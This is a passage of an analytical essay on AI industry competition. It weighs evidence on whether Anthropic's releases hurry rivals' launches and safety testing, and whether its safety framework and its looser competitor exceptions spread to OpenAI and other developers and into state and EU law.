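Critics argue that each strong Claude model pushes rivals to release sooner. A rival that brings a launch forward by three months can't save much of that time on training, because it needs a better model, so it is likely to cut time from safety tests or work with users. Anthropic's defenders reply that rivals also copy its safety practices.

The evidence for the critics' version is thin. The Financial Times' sources blamed OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 on rivals other than Anthropic. Launch dates are more suggestive. Of Anthropic's eight main versions between February 2025 and June 2026, three came out a week or less before one of OpenAI's: Claude 3.7 Sonnet before GPT-4.5, Opus 4.1 before GPT-5, and Opus 4.7 before GPT-5.5. At OpenAI's usual pace, chance would produce about one such case. This is only a hint that the companies time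 launches around each other, because there were so few launches and the one-week limit was chosen after looking at the dates.

Anthropic may have been hurrying to launch before OpenAI. Outside testing did not always suffer, since METR had unusually long access to GPT-5, but outsiders would not be able to see whether internal tests were rushed.

The defenders' main example is the safety framework. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first version.

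| Developer | First framework | Time after Anthropic's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months |
| Meta | February 2025 | Over 16 months |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Over 16 months |

A race to the top would produce this order, but so could other influences. Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. Karnofsky worked with that group in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, so some companies may have responded more to the pitch than to Anthropic. Governments were also pushing companies to adopt frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including Meta and xAI promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in February 2025, and both did so that month. Anthropic's example probably helped OpenAI move quickly and gave governments an example to cite,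 but the deadline is a simpler explanation for why Meta and xAI published.

Embedded evaluators are a more recent test of whether one company's safety practices influence another's. Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment, and OpenAI signed its agreements about nine weeks after Amodei's first essay. The influence is hard to deny because Altman was answering a public challenge, although OpenAI adopted a weaker form of the practice.

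Rivals may copy looser rules as well. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in its policy for when competitors are careless. Six months later, OpenAI added a clause about adjusting its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without them. OpenAI could have thought of this independently, since the problem is obvious to any company in a race. But if Anthropic deserves credit for the spread of safety frameworks, it may also have helped spread the exceptions.

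Williams and Freund feared that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. OpenAI has not done so, and it added requirements in November 2026. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on those frameworks. A developer covered by these laws can't quietly abandon its framework when a rival pulls ahead, though it still has considerable freedom over the contents.
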